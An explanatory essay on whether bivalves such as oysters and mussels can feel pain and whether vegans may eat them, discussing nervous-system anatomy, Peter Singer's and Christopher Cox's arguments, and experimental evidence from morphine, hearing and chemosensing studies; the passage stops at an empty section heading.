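# The oyster question: bivalve sentience and whether vegans may eat mussels

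## What bivalves are and why vegans disagree about eating them

Bivalves are molluscs with a hinged two-part shell, such as oysters, mussels, clams and scallops. Because they are animals, a vegan diet would seem to exclude them. Some people who otherwise eat as vegans do eat bivalves, mostly because they think these animals probably cannot suffer. These people are called ostrovegans or bivalve vegans.

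Suppose a host serves farmed mussels to a vegan, who eats no meat, milk, eggs or honey. The mussels grew on ropes in the sea, took their food from the water and were cooked alive. If the guest gave up milk and eggs because of what cows and hens experience, her reason for refusing the mussels depends on whether mussels experience anything. The philosopher Peter Singer has given more than one answer since 1975, and the writer Christopher Cox defended eating oysters in the magazine *Slate* in 2010.

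### How bivalves live

About 10,000 species of bivalves are known, all aquatic. *Comparative Neuroanatomy of Pediveliger Larvae of Various Bivalves* (Nikishchenko, Kolotukhina and Dyachuk, 2023) groups them by how the adults live. Oysters cement themselves to a hard surface and stay there. Mussels attach themselves with byssal threads, strong fibres made by a gland in the foot, but they can occasionally use the foot to move. Adult oysters are therefore completely sessile, meaning fixed in one place, while adult mussels are mostly so. Many clams dig into sediment with the foot, and some scallops swim by clapping their shells together. Some species combine features of several groups.

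Farmed bivalves need no feed because they filter small drifting organisms out of the water. Some of these organisms are animals. Fishcount, a project that estimates how many aquatic animals people kill for food, cites research in which a medium-sized blue mussel took in about 120 tiny animals a day in spring.

Most bivalves, including oysters, begin life as free-swimming larvae. Galtsoff (1964), in *The Nervous System*, a chapter on the anatomy of the American oyster, reports that fully grown larvae have eyes and that adults lack them, while scallops keep theirs. The adult oyster senses the world mainly through tentacles along the edge of the mantle, the sheet of tissue that lines the shell. The tentacles contract when a shadow passes, and they detect traces of chemicals and changes in temperature. The oyster can do little with this information, because its major movements consist of tightening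 and relaxing the muscle that closes the shell. Its ancestors had a foot and the nerve centre that goes with one, and Galtsoff treats the oyster's simplicity as an adaptation to a settled life, not a primitive trait.

### Ganglia, nerve cords and the phrase "central nervous system"

A ganglion is a cluster of nerve cell bodies. The typical adult bivalve has three pairs: cerebral ganglia near the mouth, pedal ganglia at the base of the foot, and visceral ganglia towards the rear. Nerve cords join them, and in many species the two ganglia in a pair are fused. Adult oysters have no foot, so they have no pedal ganglia.

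Each pair of ganglia has a different function. The visceral ganglia, usually the largest, influence the heartbeat and the movements of the gills and shell. The pedal ganglia can make the foot contract locally, but a clam can't dig unless they are connected to its cerebral ganglia. In oysters, another nerve runs around the whole edge of the mantle and can carry signals from a touch at any point to the rest of the nervous system.

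Reliable cell counts are rare. *A Stereological Study of the Three Types of Ganglia* (Tantiwisawaruji, Rocha and colleagues, 2022) examined the peppery furrow shell, a clam about three centimetres long, using a sampling method designed to avoid the errors of simple counts on microscope slides. It found on average about 12,000 neural cells in each cerebral ganglion and over 68,000 in the fused visceral ganglion. Those totals include glia, the cells that support neurons, and some pigmented cells. Glia outnumbered neurons by roughly 1.2 or 1.3 to one in the cerebral ganglia and 1.8 to one in the visceral. Applying these ratios gives a little over 5,000 neurons in each cerebral ganglion and about 24,000 in the visceral.

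*Distribution of Molecules Related to Neurotransmission in the Nervous System* (Kotsyuba, Kalachev and colleagues, 2020) reports higher figures for a much larger animal, a mussel 10 to 15 centimetres long. It gives about 17,000 cells in each cerebral ganglion, 39,000 in the pedal and 62,000 in the visceral pair, or about 135,000 in total. These numbers deserve less trust. The visceral total is almost exactly 506 neurons per thin slice multiplied by 122 slices, so it looks like an extrapolation, and this method can count a cell twice if it spans two slices. Together, the two papers suggest that bivalves have tens of thousands of neurons, and large mussels perhaps more than 100,000. Nobody knows how many neurons it takes to feel something, so the count alone cannot settle whether a mussel does.

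Researchers disagree about whether these ganglia amount to a central nervous system, but the disagreement is about the word "central" and has little to do with anatomy. Galtsoff wrote of the "absence of a central nervous system" in the oyster, meaning that it has no brain or major centre that controls everything else. He still found its reactions "well integrated", and he compared the structure of its ganglia, a core of fibres inside a layer of cells, to the white and grey matter of vertebrates. Nikishchenko and colleagues describe an "adult bivalve central nervous system" made up of the three pairs of ganglia, and Tantiwisawaruji and colleagues use the phrase in the same way. Nikishchenko and colleagues also see a tendency towards decentralization in bivalves, with reduced cerebral ganglia and more developed visceral ones.

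The claim that bivalves have no central nervous system is therefore a poor reason to eat them, because it is true only if "central" means a single commanding organ. They do have a central nervous system if the term covers ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells that coordinate the body. But that is also a poor reason to leave them alone, since ganglia might coordinate a heart, a foot and a shell without the animal feeling anything. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation that urges people not to harm bivalves, regards the degree of centralization as perhaps the most important evidence about whether an animal is sentient. If that is right, we need to know how much information the ganglia bring together, which we can't learn from whether the nervous system is called central.

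The answer may also differ from one bivalve to another. In scallops and some clams, neurons that use the same chemical messenger sit together in clusters. Kotsyuba and colleagues found no such clusters in the mussel they studied, and report that the clusters occur only in bivalves that move freely, not in attached mussels and oysters. They suggest that the difference reflects more complex circuits for controlling muscles. Their proposal concerns movement, not feeling, but it is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions about oysters to scallops, or the reverse.

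### Nociception, pain and sentience

A cook touches a hot pan. Nerve endings in her fingers respond to the heat, and a reflex pulls her hand away before she feels any pain. The pain comes a moment later, and for the rest of the evening she picks up pans with a cloth.

Nociception is the cook's nerves detecting the heat, and it can trigger the reflex without any feeling. Pain is the hurt she feels, an unpleasant experience of the kind linked to injury. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, above all for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. She remains sentient when nothing hurts, and an animal that never felt pain could still be sentient if it felt, say, hunger or relief.

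Researchers who study other invertebrates also distinguish nociception from pain. *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus* (2026), a study of Norway lobsters, defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli" and treats pain as related but distinct. According to *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* (2024), a study of prawns, a nociceptive reflex stops damage in the short term, whereas pain, where it has evolved, protects an animal for longer by changing its behaviour so that it avoids further harm and recovers.

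A mussel snapping shut therefore proves little. The closing may be a reflex like the one that pulls a cook's hand off a hot pan, but with no pain afterwards. Evidence of pain has to be something a reflex would not explain, and even that would fall short of proof, because nobody can ask the animal. There is little such evidence for bivalves. *Welfare of bivalves in aquaculture?* (Schotanus, van de Vis and Steins, 2022) reports a first search of the scientific literature, made for two Dutch foundations, one concerned with shellfish quality and the other with protecting fish. The search found no paper that directly showed whether bivalves are sentient.

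### Two grounds for being vegan

The dinner guest's answer depends on why she is vegan. One possible reason comes from the best-known definition of veganism. The Vegan Society's *Definition of veganism* describes a way of living that seeks to exclude "all forms of exploitation of, and cruelty to, animals", as far as is possible and practicable. In diet, this means "dispensing with all products derived wholly or partly from animals". The society names shellfish among the foods that all vegans avoid. A version of the definition has been in use since at least the winter of 1988.

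That definition does not depend on sentience. An ostrovegan could reasonably reply that nobody can be cruel to a creature that feels nothing. But the society lists "exploitation" separately from "cruelty", and its sentence on diet covers every animal product, whatever the animal can feel. The allowance for what is practicable does not help the guest either if bread and salad are also on the table. By this definition, a person who chooses mussels over beans is not eating as a vegan.

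The other ground is suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* sets out the argument that industrial animal farming is wrong because it causes animals pain, and it is wrong to cause animals pain in raising them for food when alternatives are readily available. The same moral premise applies to mussel farming, but the factual premise is in doubt. Few people deny that pigs and hens suffer on industrial farms, but we don't know whether mussels can suffer. A veganism based on suffering therefore rules out eating bivalves only if they can suffer, or if the chance that they can is reason enough not to eat them.

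Vegans have long objected to both the exploitation of animals and their suffering. Donald Watson, one of the society's founders, wrote in 1947 against exploiting creatures "whose feelings are much the same as our own". A vegan who held either objection would not eat cows or hens. Mussels, however, may not be able to suffer, in which case only the objection to exploitation would rule out eating them.

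A vegan might object to killing or using mussels even if mussels feel nothing. Philosophers have offered several accounts of why killing an animal is wrong. One is that it deprives the animal of a life worth living, which is hard to apply to a creature for which nothing is ever good or bad. Another is that it treats the animal as a mere tool. This objection isn't explicitly about feeling, but anyone who applies it to mussels has to explain why it doesn't also apply to bean plants. Schotanus and colleagues mention the view that all living beings have intrinsic value, sentient or not. That view would protect beans as well as mussels, so it can't by itself explain why a vegan should eat beans but not mussels.

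People who argue about ostroveganism are often arguing about different questions. One is whether someone who eats mussels may call herself a vegan, which depends on the definition of veganism and cannot be settled by evidence about mussels' nervous systems. Another is whether mussels can suffer, which is a question of fact. A third is what to eat while the facts are uncertain, which depends on how much weight to give a small chance of suffering. A person can accept the Vegan Society's definition, stop calling herself a vegan, and still think that she does nothing wrong in eating mussels. Someone else can think that mussels almost certainly feel nothing but still avoid them, because she does not want to take the risk or because she finds it easier to follow a rule against eating any animals.

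### How many bivalves people farm

The question of whether to eat bivalves concerns a very large number of animals. Fishcount estimates that farms harvested 360 to 900 billion bivalves in 2022. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* quotes an older estimate of 37 to 120 billion farmed fish a year, so even the low figure for bivalves is three times the high figure for fish.

The estimate of bivalve numbers starts from the tonnages published by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. It converts them into numbers of animals using estimates of average individual weight, much as Fishcount does for wild fish. Small errors in those weights change the total a lot, which helps explain why the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. As a rough check, reported production of all farmed molluscs was 18.9 million tonnes in 2022, and Fishcount puts their number at 390 billion to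 one trillion. That works out at roughly 19 to 48 grams per animal, a believable average for a harvest that mixes small clams and mussels with heavier oysters.

The figure probably understates the number of bivalves that die for the trade. It excludes bivalves gathered or dredged from the wild, animals that die on the farm before harvest, and young mussels that die during collection or in hatcheries. Another 31 to 95 billion farmed molluscs appear in the production records without a named species, and some may be bivalves.

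## Peter Singer's answers since 1975 and Christopher Cox's 2010 essay

Peter Singer first wrote that people could eat oysters, then that they had better not, and later that they probably could. He mostly changed how he dealt with not knowing whether oysters feel pain, and he did not attribute either reversal to a discovery about them.

### Singer's changes of mind, 1975 to 2010

Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human being. To judge which animals can suffer, he looked at their behaviour and nervous systems. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for fish than for mammals, and weaker still for crustaceans and molluscs. Singer suggested that somewhere between a shrimp and an oyster was as good a place as any to draw the line. This put oysters, mussels and scallops among the animals people could eat, and he went on eating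 them occasionally after he had otherwise become a vegetarian.

Singer withdrew this advice in the 1990 edition. He wrote that nobody can say with any confidence that these creatures feel pain, but that "one can equally have little confidence in saying that they do not feel pain" (quoted in Cox 2010). He added that if they do feel pain, a meal of oysters or mussels hurts a considerable number of them. Because they are also easy to avoid, he thought it better not to eat them.

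Singer changed his answer without new information about oysters. He doubted both in 1975 and in 1990 that they feel pain. At first he took the weakness of the evidence as permission to eat them, but by 1990 he thought it was a reason to abstain, since abstaining is so easy.

Expected harm is the harm an act would do if the animal is sentient, multiplied by the probability that it is, so it rises with the number of animals in a meal. Singer gave no probability, but suppose it is one in a thousand. Eating a dozen oysters then carries the same expected harm as a 1.2 per cent chance of doing equal harm to one animal that certainly can suffer. Someone who would be just as happy with soup might decide not to take that chance. If the probability is one in a billion, the dozen hardly matters. The 1990 argument therefore works only if the probability is more than tiny, and having "little confidence"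 either way doesn't establish how large it is.

The only report of Singer's view in 2009 is second-hand. The Catholic League's *Clam Rights*, an attack on Singer by an American religious pressure group, repeats a statement by the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof that Singer was unsure whether shellfish can suffer and so tended to avoid them. That fits his 1990 position. But "shellfish" can include crabs and lobsters, for which the evidence of pain is much better, so we can infer little from this about his view of oysters.

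When Cox emailed him about oysters in 2010, Singer replied, "I've gone back and forth on this over the years." He thought there was perhaps "a scintilla more doubt" about whether oysters can feel pain than about whether plants can, but he called it "extremely improbable" that oysters do. He said a person could either give oysters the benefit of the doubt or say that, unless new evidence of a capacity for pain appeared, the doubt was too slight to be a good reason for avoiding sustainably produced oysters.

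Singer's estimate of the chance that oysters feel pain had fallen, since someone who has little confidence that they feel no pain cannot also think it extremely improbable that they do. His email mentions no study that led him to lower it. He had also changed who has to produce the evidence. In 1990 the uncertainty was enough to justify abstaining, but the more permissive position in the email lets people eat oysters until somebody finds signs of pain.

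Singer's email also omits the point that oysters are easy to avoid, which was as true in 2010 as in 1990. If giving something up is almost no trouble, even a very small chance of causing pain might be reason enough. Anyone who rejects that argument has to say either that some chances are too small to consider or that giving up oysters has drawbacks of its own. Singer made the first argument in the email and added the second in 2023.

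### Singer since 2021

Early in 2021, Paul Shapiro, host of the Business for Good Podcast, asked Singer a question on behalf of his parents, vegetarians who still ate oysters and clams under what they called the Peter Singer Principle. In the episode *Maximizing the Good We Can Do*, Singer replied that they were "okay". He said he had not changed his views and still saw no real evidence that oysters, clams, mussels or scallops are sentient.

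He was right that there was little evidence, but few people had looked for it, and Animal Ethics argues that there is no conclusive reason to deny that bivalves are sentient. In 2024, Singer said in EcoWatch, an environmental news site, that some people had questioned whether fish are sentient after his first edition came out, but that later research allowed more confidence that they are. The same might happen with oysters. If researchers instead looked hard and found nothing, the lack of evidence would count for much more than it does now.

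*Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer's thorough revision of the 1975 book, accepts eating oysters but not scallops or clams, according to The Guardian. If that is right, Singer changed his mind about scallops and clams within about two years, possibly because scallops and many clams move about, while adult oysters don't. This would also be his only change since 1975 that looks like a response to facts about the animals.

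Mussels are harder to classify because they can move a little. Green Matters' *Peter Singer's 'Animal Liberation Now' Adds Climate Change Discourse* (2023) reports on a talk in New York that June, where Singer said that he and his wife keep a vegan home. When he travels, he occasionally eats dairy products, eggs, or bivalves such as oysters and mussels. There is no serious doubt that cows and hens can suffer, so his reason for eating dairy and eggs must differ from his reason for eating oysters.

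Singer explains the cheese by saying that he judges by consequences. He told EcoWatch that he is a "flexible" vegan, unlike a religious person who thinks it wrong to eat even a little forbidden meat. He wants to avoid supporting industries that treat animals badly, and a small purchase when there is not much else to eat supports them very little. He did not mention bivalves, but this reasoning helps to explain how his advice about them could change while his principles stayed the same. For someone who judges by consequences, whether to eat oysters depends on how likely they are to feel pain and on what she would eat instead, so a revised estimate of either can change the answer.

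In the interviews he gave around the new edition, Singer spoke mainly about oysters. In *Talking with Peter Singer, Hero to the Animal Rights Movement*, Schiffman (2023) asked him how far down the scale he would go. Singer said that research now shows that fish feel pain, and that there is good evidence for some invertebrates, such as octopuses and lobsters, but that it "seems very unlikely that oysters can feel pain". He concluded that not all animals can. In Our Hen House's *Transcript for Episode 698, Interview with Peter Singer*, also from 2023, he gave a more general reason, saying he assumes that an animal needs a reasonably complex central nervous system to feel pain. He was discussing insects, and said he did not know whether they are conscious, but the assumption would count at least as heavily against oysters feeling pain.

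Plant Based News' *Are Oysters Vegan?* quotes a further argument from an interview Singer gave around April 2023. He thought it unlikely that oysters feel pain, but said that even someone who disagrees might cause no more pain by eating them than by eating plants, because ploughing and harvesting often kill rodents. This answers the 1990 point that oysters are easy to avoid, since a person who gives them up will eat something else, and growing that food may hurt animals that certainly can suffer. Singer gave no figures, and whether the comparison favours oysters depends on how many rodents die for a given amount of food.

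### Cox's argument

Christopher Cox ate no meat, dairy or eggs, but he ate oysters. In his 2010 essay for Slate, he accepted that this meant he shouldn't call himself a vegan. He didn't mind losing the label, because he wanted to know what was right to eat, not what would keep him a vegan.

He gives two reasons for becoming one: raising animals for food damages the planet, and it makes the animals suffer. He then imagines an animal that thrives in a factory-farm cage, lives on nutrients from the air and feels nothing when it dies. Killing it for dinner would be fine, he says, even if it looked like a cross between a rabbit and a puppy. Oysters come close enough to this for him, and his case rests on five premises:

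1. Farmed oysters do little environmental damage.
2. Oysters have no central nervous system, so they are unlikely to feel pain in a way that resembles ours.
3. Oysters can't move, so they don't respond to injury as a pig, a herring or a lobster does.
4. Belonging to the animal kingdom is not morally relevant in itself.
5. Nobody can be completely sure whether plants feel pain, so a similar lack of certainty about oysters is no reason to avoid them.

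If all five are true, Cox's two reasons for being vegan don't apply to oysters. But he says only that those reasons "should suffice" for becoming a vegan, which doesn't rule out others. Someone who objects to using animals at all has another reason, which the essay doesn't discuss. Cox therefore overstates his case when he says that "even the strictest ethicist" should be comfortable eating oysters.

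On the environment, Cox says that farms supply 95 per cent of the oysters people eat, that nobody clears forest or grows grain to feed them, and that farmers can mostly harvest them without accidentally killing other animals. He advises against eating clams and mussels because boats often dredge them from the seabed, which disrupts a whole ecosystem. This objection doesn't apply to mussels grown on ropes, and most of his case for oysters supports eating those too. It gives much less support for eating scallops, because they swim.

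The premise about the animal kingdom is the hardest to dispute, and Cox takes it from Singer. *Animal Liberation* says that species should not determine whose pain matters. Cox argues that it would be just as arbitrary to protect oysters merely because biologists classify them as animals. Singer's answers are consistent with this, since he has always asked whether oysters feel pain. But the premise doesn't settle whether there is another reason to spare oysters, which depends on what they can feel.

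### Nervous systems and movement

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad answered Cox in *Doubts and Benefits*. He agrees that oysters have no central nervous system, although some anatomists use that term for bivalve ganglia. But he objects that oysters do have a nervous system, part of which detects harmful stimuli. He says this part resembles its counterparts in other invertebrates and in vertebrates in anatomy, physiology and response to drugs.

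He also points to a weakness in Cox's wording. Cox says that oysters are unlikely to feel pain "in a way resembling ours", but pain could be very unlike ours and still be bad for the oyster. Cox needs to show that oysters probably feel nothing, and their lack of a central nervous system doesn't show that. At most it suggests that whatever they feel is simpler or less unified than human pain.

Harnad then claims too much in the other direction. He describes the oyster's nociceptive system as "pain-sensing" and says that oysters behave as if they feel pain. But nociception can occur without pain, so finding it in oysters doesn't show that they feel any. Their behaviour adds little, because a reflex could explain the few things they do. Harnad also says that the likeness between oysters and humans is "just a matter of degree", which may be true, but a small degree of likeness is weak evidence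 that oysters feel pain.

Cox's remark about movement is true only in the sense that adult oysters can't move from place to place. We judge that a pig is in pain partly because it struggles and squeals. An oyster could do neither even if it were in agony, so its stillness is much what we would expect whether or not it feels pain. Because immobility removes one of the usual ways of detecting pain, it should leave us less sure whether oysters feel it, not more confident that they don't. Immobility would count against pain more directly if animals that can't escape have no use for it, but Cox doesn't make that evolutionary argument.

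### Doubt about oysters and doubt about plants

Cox's best objection to Singer concerns the sentence from 1990. If we should avoid oysters because we can't be confident that they feel no pain, he asks, what about plants? Cox writes that Singer "hasn't made a stand against alfalfa abuse", even though we can't be completely confident that plants feel no pain either.

This does show that uncertainty alone is not enough reason to avoid eating something. Harnad agrees that nobody can be certain about any mind except their own, and Singer had made much the same point. *Do Animals Feel Pain?* (1990), the Animal Rights Library's excerpt from the same edition of *Animal Liberation*, says that pain is a mental event that nobody can observe in anyone else, whether a best friend or a stray dog. Doubt of that kind would also rule out eating lettuce, so anyone who wants to spare oysters because of doubt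 has to explain why the doubt about oysters is more serious.

Cox is right that we lack "complete confidence" about whether plants or oysters feel pain, but his argument needs the chance of pain to be about the same in both, or too small to matter in either. Being unsure about both doesn't make pain equally likely in both, and oysters have neurons and ganglia, which plants lack. Singer told Schiffman that plants don't seem to have the kind of nervous system that we associate with pain, and that there is no body of research showing they feel it, as there is for fish.

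Singer and Harnad agree that oysters have nerves and plants do not, but they disagree about how much a simple nervous system, in an animal that does very little, should raise the probability of pain. In 2010 Singer called the difference between oysters and plants a scintilla, which puts the two very close together. Harnad lists oysters with cows, pigs, chickens, fish and lobsters, as animals that have nervous systems and behave as if they feel pain. Nobody in this exchange shows how large the difference is.

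Harnad also argues from need. People have to eat plants to survive, so even if plants showed the same signs of pain as animals, we would have to eat them and hope that they don't feel, but nobody has to eat oysters. He accuses Cox of refusing oysters the benefit of the doubt only because he likes the taste, which is roughly how most meat eaters justify eating cows and pigs. Cox invites this accusation when he calls it "foolish to deprive yourself" of a plate of oysters. The comparison with meat eaters is a little unfair, though, because Cox thinks oysters probably feel nothing, whereas most people who eat beef don't believe that of cows. Harnad grants that it would be far better if everyone ate only oysters and plants.

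The argument from need shows that we may eat enough plants to live on, but not that every extra helping of beans is better than a helping of oysters. If a bean plant and an oyster were equally likely to feel pain, and would suffer equally if they did, then replacing some of the beans with oysters would not be worse unless it killed more individuals. Our need for food wouldn't favor the beans, because either food would meet it. Harnad's advice to eat only plants therefore depends on his other claim, that oysters are more likely than plants to feel pain. He is very probably right, since oysters at least have nerves. But if the chance that oysters feel pain is as slight as Singer thought in 2010, the deaths of a few rodents in a bean field could outweigh it.

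## The evidence on whether bivalves feel pain, from 1999 to 2026

Singer called it extremely improbable that oysters feel pain, but he cited no experiment on oysters. In experiments that bear on the question, biologists have measured morphine in injured mussels, played sounds to oysters and recorded from a sense organ in clams. None of these experiments tested for pain directly, so their value as evidence depends on what else could explain the results.

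### Morphine in mussels

Mussels make morphine, the drug doctors give people for severe pain. In 1999 Sonetti and colleagues reported that its level in mussels' nervous and immune tissue rose after the researchers cut the posterior adductor, one of the muscles that close the shell. In *Can Bivalves Suffer?*, an essay that collects much of the evidence for caution, Brian Tomasik infers that cutting a live mussel may be painful.

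Cadet and colleagues (2002) moved whole blue mussels quickly from room temperature into the cold, and the level of morphine-like substances in their pedal ganglia rose significantly, by an amount that changed over time. Undisturbed mussels also had these substances, along with the receptors they act on, so the system seems to work constantly, not only in emergencies. The team cited other work in which starved mussels had more morphine in their ganglia. Adult oysters lack pedal ganglia, so it is unclear how far the cold result applies to them.

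Cadet and colleagues surmised that morphine limits the excitation a stressor causes and helps the body return to normal. David Cascio, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that bivalves have only reflexes and interprets the finding in much the same way. He points out that opioids relieve pain but also suppress bodily functions an animal can do without under stress, and that this suppression could be useful even to an animal that felt nothing.

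Tomasik replies that damping a stress reaction is already a crude form of pain relief. He says this because he defines pain broadly, counting any reaction that redirects an animal's resources towards a problem as a rudimentary part of it. By that definition, mussels probably have a little pain. But the definition doesn't require an unpleasant experience, which is what worries most people who hesitate to eat mussels. Tomasik accepts the consequences and thinks that plants and fungi are marginally sentient too.

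Morphine levels rise with cold and hunger as well as after wounds, which counts slightly against calling the morphine a painkiller. It could still be one, because cold and hunger are also unpleasant for animals that can feel them. It would help to know whether injured mussels react more strongly after being given naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. Even if they do, the morphine might be suppressing nociception in an animal that feels no pain.

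### The argument from immobility

The evolutionary psychologist Diana Fleischman supplied the argument missing from Cox's remark about movement. Tomasik says her 2013 essay, *The ethical case for eating oysters and mussels*, is the main reason some effective altruists eat bivalves. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

She argues that because nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, species tend to lose the parts they no longer need, as fish in dark caves have lost much of their visual system. Pain helps an animal by making it move away from whatever is harming it and avoid the same thing later. An oyster can't move away. If pain does nothing for it, natural selection should have favoured oysters that used no energy on pain, and oysters today probably feel none. The argument was still in use in June 2025, when KatSpartz's post *If you want to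 be vegan but you worry about health effects*, on the forum LessWrong, gave "few neurons, immobile" as the grounds for thinking that mussels and oysters are unlikely to be sentient.

The argument doesn't cover every bivalve, because scallops and file shells swim and many clams dig. A scallop's heart also beats faster when the animal detects signs of a predator, which Animal Ethics treats as a possible symptom of fear. But a faster heartbeat would be just as useful to a scallop that was about to swim and felt nothing. Most other bivalves can swim as larvae, so pain might help them early in life. However, an oyster loses its eyes and foot after it settles, and it could lose any capacity for pain too.

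Even an adult oyster can avoid harm in one way, by closing its shell. Animal Ethics suggests that pain could help a bivalve do this at the right times, which matters because a closed bivalve can't feed. In one experiment, freshwater pearl mussels stayed shut for longer when they were alone than when they shared a tank, which makes sense if each animal is safer in a group. Immobility probably makes pain less useful, without making it useless. An animal that mainly chooses between opening and closing has fewer decisions for pain to guide, and a reflex whose sensitivity varies with the circumstances could produce the same behaviour.

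Bivalves can also grow defences. Tomasik describes a study of blue mussels in an estuary in Maine, where mussels living among many predators had thicker shells and held on more strongly than those in safer places. Substances from crabs or from dead mussels set off the change. Faunalytics' *What Does The Future Hold For ‘Low Trophic’ Sea Life?*, an overview for animal advocates, describes a similar result in oysters, which grew larger, heavier and stronger shells near crabs. Plants grow defences too, and Tomasik thinks this should raise our estimate of plant sentience without changing our estimate for mussels. It seems simpler to conclude that growing a thicker shell is poor evidence of feeling.

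Tomasik's better objection is that the ancestors oysters share with octopuses may have been more sentient than oysters are now. Oysters might retain some of that capacity even though it no longer does anything useful. Fleischman had considered this possibility and called it "very unlikely because pain is biologically expensive". Tomasik answers that animals carry many leftover traits that perfect selection would have removed. He compares a nervous system to a large computer program, which is hard to make as efficient through small revisions as it would be if rewritten from scratch. He adds that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still can't work out its behaviour from the map, while an oyster has thousands of neurons.

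Fleischman has the stronger argument about oysters. Evolution has already removed unused parts of the adult oyster's nervous system, such as the pedal ganglia. Tomasik also says that leftover processing need not show in behaviour, which makes his suggestion equally hard to support or refute.

Still, Fleischman's argument depends on how much energy the capacity for pain requires, which nobody has measured. If pain needs a large and specialised piece of brain, an oyster would save a lot of energy by losing it. But if some feeling comes with any network of neurons that coordinates a body, an oyster couldn't save the energy without giving up the coordination. The argument is a good reason to think pain is less likely in oysters than in scallops, but it doesn't show how unlikely pain is in either.

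### What oysters and clams detect

Oysters respond to sound, although they have no ears. In *The sense of hearing in the Pacific oyster, Magallana gigas*, Charifi, Sow and colleagues (2017) tested two groups of 16 oysters in a tank that stood on tennis balls, boards and sandboxes to keep out vibration. They glued a small electromagnet to each half of the shell to measure how far it was open. They played pure tones for three minutes at a time and counted a response if an oyster closed by at least 10 per cent while the sound was fading in.

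The oysters responded to frequencies from 10 to just under 1,000 hertz. In each test between 10 and 200 hertz, 60 to 95 per cent of them responded. They closed furthest at 10 to 20 hertz and at 90 to 100 hertz, by roughly half their normal range, and afterwards they slowly reopened. Breaking waves and cargo ships make noise at these frequencies. The oyster toadfish, which eats young oysters, calls at 90 to 100 hertz, though Charifi and colleagues say any link with predators is speculation.

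They also point out that a partial closure cannot be told apart from a response to a nociceptive stimulus. They conclude that oysters can probably hear quieter sounds than the ones that make them close. The oysters may have closed because the sound was intense enough to be harmful, or merely because they detected it. Measuring the shell can't distinguish the two, let alone show whether the oysters felt pain.

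Bivalves also detect chemicals, partly through the osphradium, a patch of sensory tissue near the gills. In *What do oysters smell?*, Rato, Joaquim and colleagues (2023) showed that the osphradium of Pacific oysters responds to amino acids. In *Electrophysiological responses of the clam (Ruditapes decussatus) osphradium to amino acids*, Rato, Costa and colleagues (2025) also tested carpet shell clams with smells that could signal danger. They put electrodes near the osphradium and sent water over it from tanks that had held crabs or other bivalves.

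The clams did not respond to water from live, closed bivalves or from crabs, even crabs that had recently eaten mussel flesh. They responded about as strongly to water from bivalves with half the shell removed as to cysteine, the amino acid used as the standard. Water from chopped flesh produced a response about 30 per cent stronger than the standard. Responses did not differ significantly between injured clams, oysters and mussels. In preliminary tests, the clams had also responded to water from crabs that were eating bivalves, so they were apparently detecting the injured bivalves rather than the crabs.

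In a separate test, the researchers checked whether clams became less active in water from opened clams. Their activity fell slightly over 150 minutes, but not significantly. This is weak evidence about whether clams act on such cues, because the researchers had diluted the water to one part in 100, close to the dilution at which the osphradium stopped responding (about one part in 126).

The electrodes recorded a sense organ responding to a chemical, which it must do whether or not the animal then feels anything. Cascio compares this to our pupils, which narrow in bright light without our noticing. Injured flesh may simply leak amino acids, which the osphradium detects anyway, so the results do not establish that clams smell their neighbours' distress. The researchers had cut the adductor muscles of the clams under the electrodes and removed half of each shell, but the experiment did not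 examine whether those clams felt pain. Portugal requires no ethical approval for such work on molluscs other than cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid.

### Eight criteria for sentience

The law treats cephalopods differently partly because researchers have looked for more than senses and reflexes. Birch, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*, drew on over 300 studies of cephalopods and of crabs, lobsters and their relatives. Their review helped to bring both groups under the United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022. It used eight sentience criteria, observable features of nerves or behaviour that count as evidence of sentience without proving it:

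1. **Nociceptors:** the animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. **Integrative brain regions:** parts of its brain can combine information from different senses.
3. **Integrated nociception:** nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. **Analgesia:** its own chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers and local anaesthetics, change its response to harm in a way that fits relief from pain or distress.
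5. **Motivational trade-offs:** it weighs a harm or threat against a reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it compares them on a single scale.
6. **Flexible self-protection:** it guards, grooms or rubs a wound in a way that suggests it represents where the injury is.
7. **Sophisticated associative learning:** it learns to connect harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways to avoid harm, and does more than link two things that happen at the same time.
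8. **Analgesia preference:** when injured, it learns to give itself a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or puts the drug ahead of needs such as food.

In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an early version of a review that appeared in 2026, Schnell, Browning and colleagues rate their confidence that a group of animals meets each criterion on the list. "Very high" confidence means there is no reasonable doubt, and "high" means there is good evidence that clearly outweighs any evidence against. "Medium" and "low" cover evidence that is doubtful, conflicting or thin, and a separate label marks questions on which they found no research.

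The criteria leave out bodily stress responses, such as a scallop's faster heartbeat, because these responses and pain can each occur without the other. The mussels' morphine could still count under the fourth criterion, but only if it changed how they behaved when injured.

One experiment on octopuses shows the kind of evidence that is missing for bivalves. The biologist Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with dilute acetic acid and kept them in the chamber they had liked best. The octopuses groomed the injected spot with their beaks, stripping away skin, and later avoided that chamber. An injection of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, stopped the grooming, and injured octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received it. A simple reflex would not explain all this. Schnell and colleagues still have medium confidence that octopuses meet the eighth criterion, rather than higher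 confidence, because no group of injured octopuses got salt water instead of lidocaine as their second injection.

The published review, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), reports high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six of the eight criteria, squid meet five, and nautiluses, which researchers have studied little, meet one. Groups fell short because the evidence was insufficient, and the reviewers were never confident that any group had failed a criterion.

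Not everyone accepts that such evidence shows pain even in octopuses. *Sentience, Pain, and Anesthesia in Advanced Invertebrates*, a journal editorial, describes an article in which Key and Brown argue that awareness of pain requires a kind of circuitry found in human brains but not in cephalopod brains. If they are right, bivalves almost certainly feel no pain either. But their test is based on the human brain, and a very different nervous system might produce pain in another way.

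### How bivalves compare

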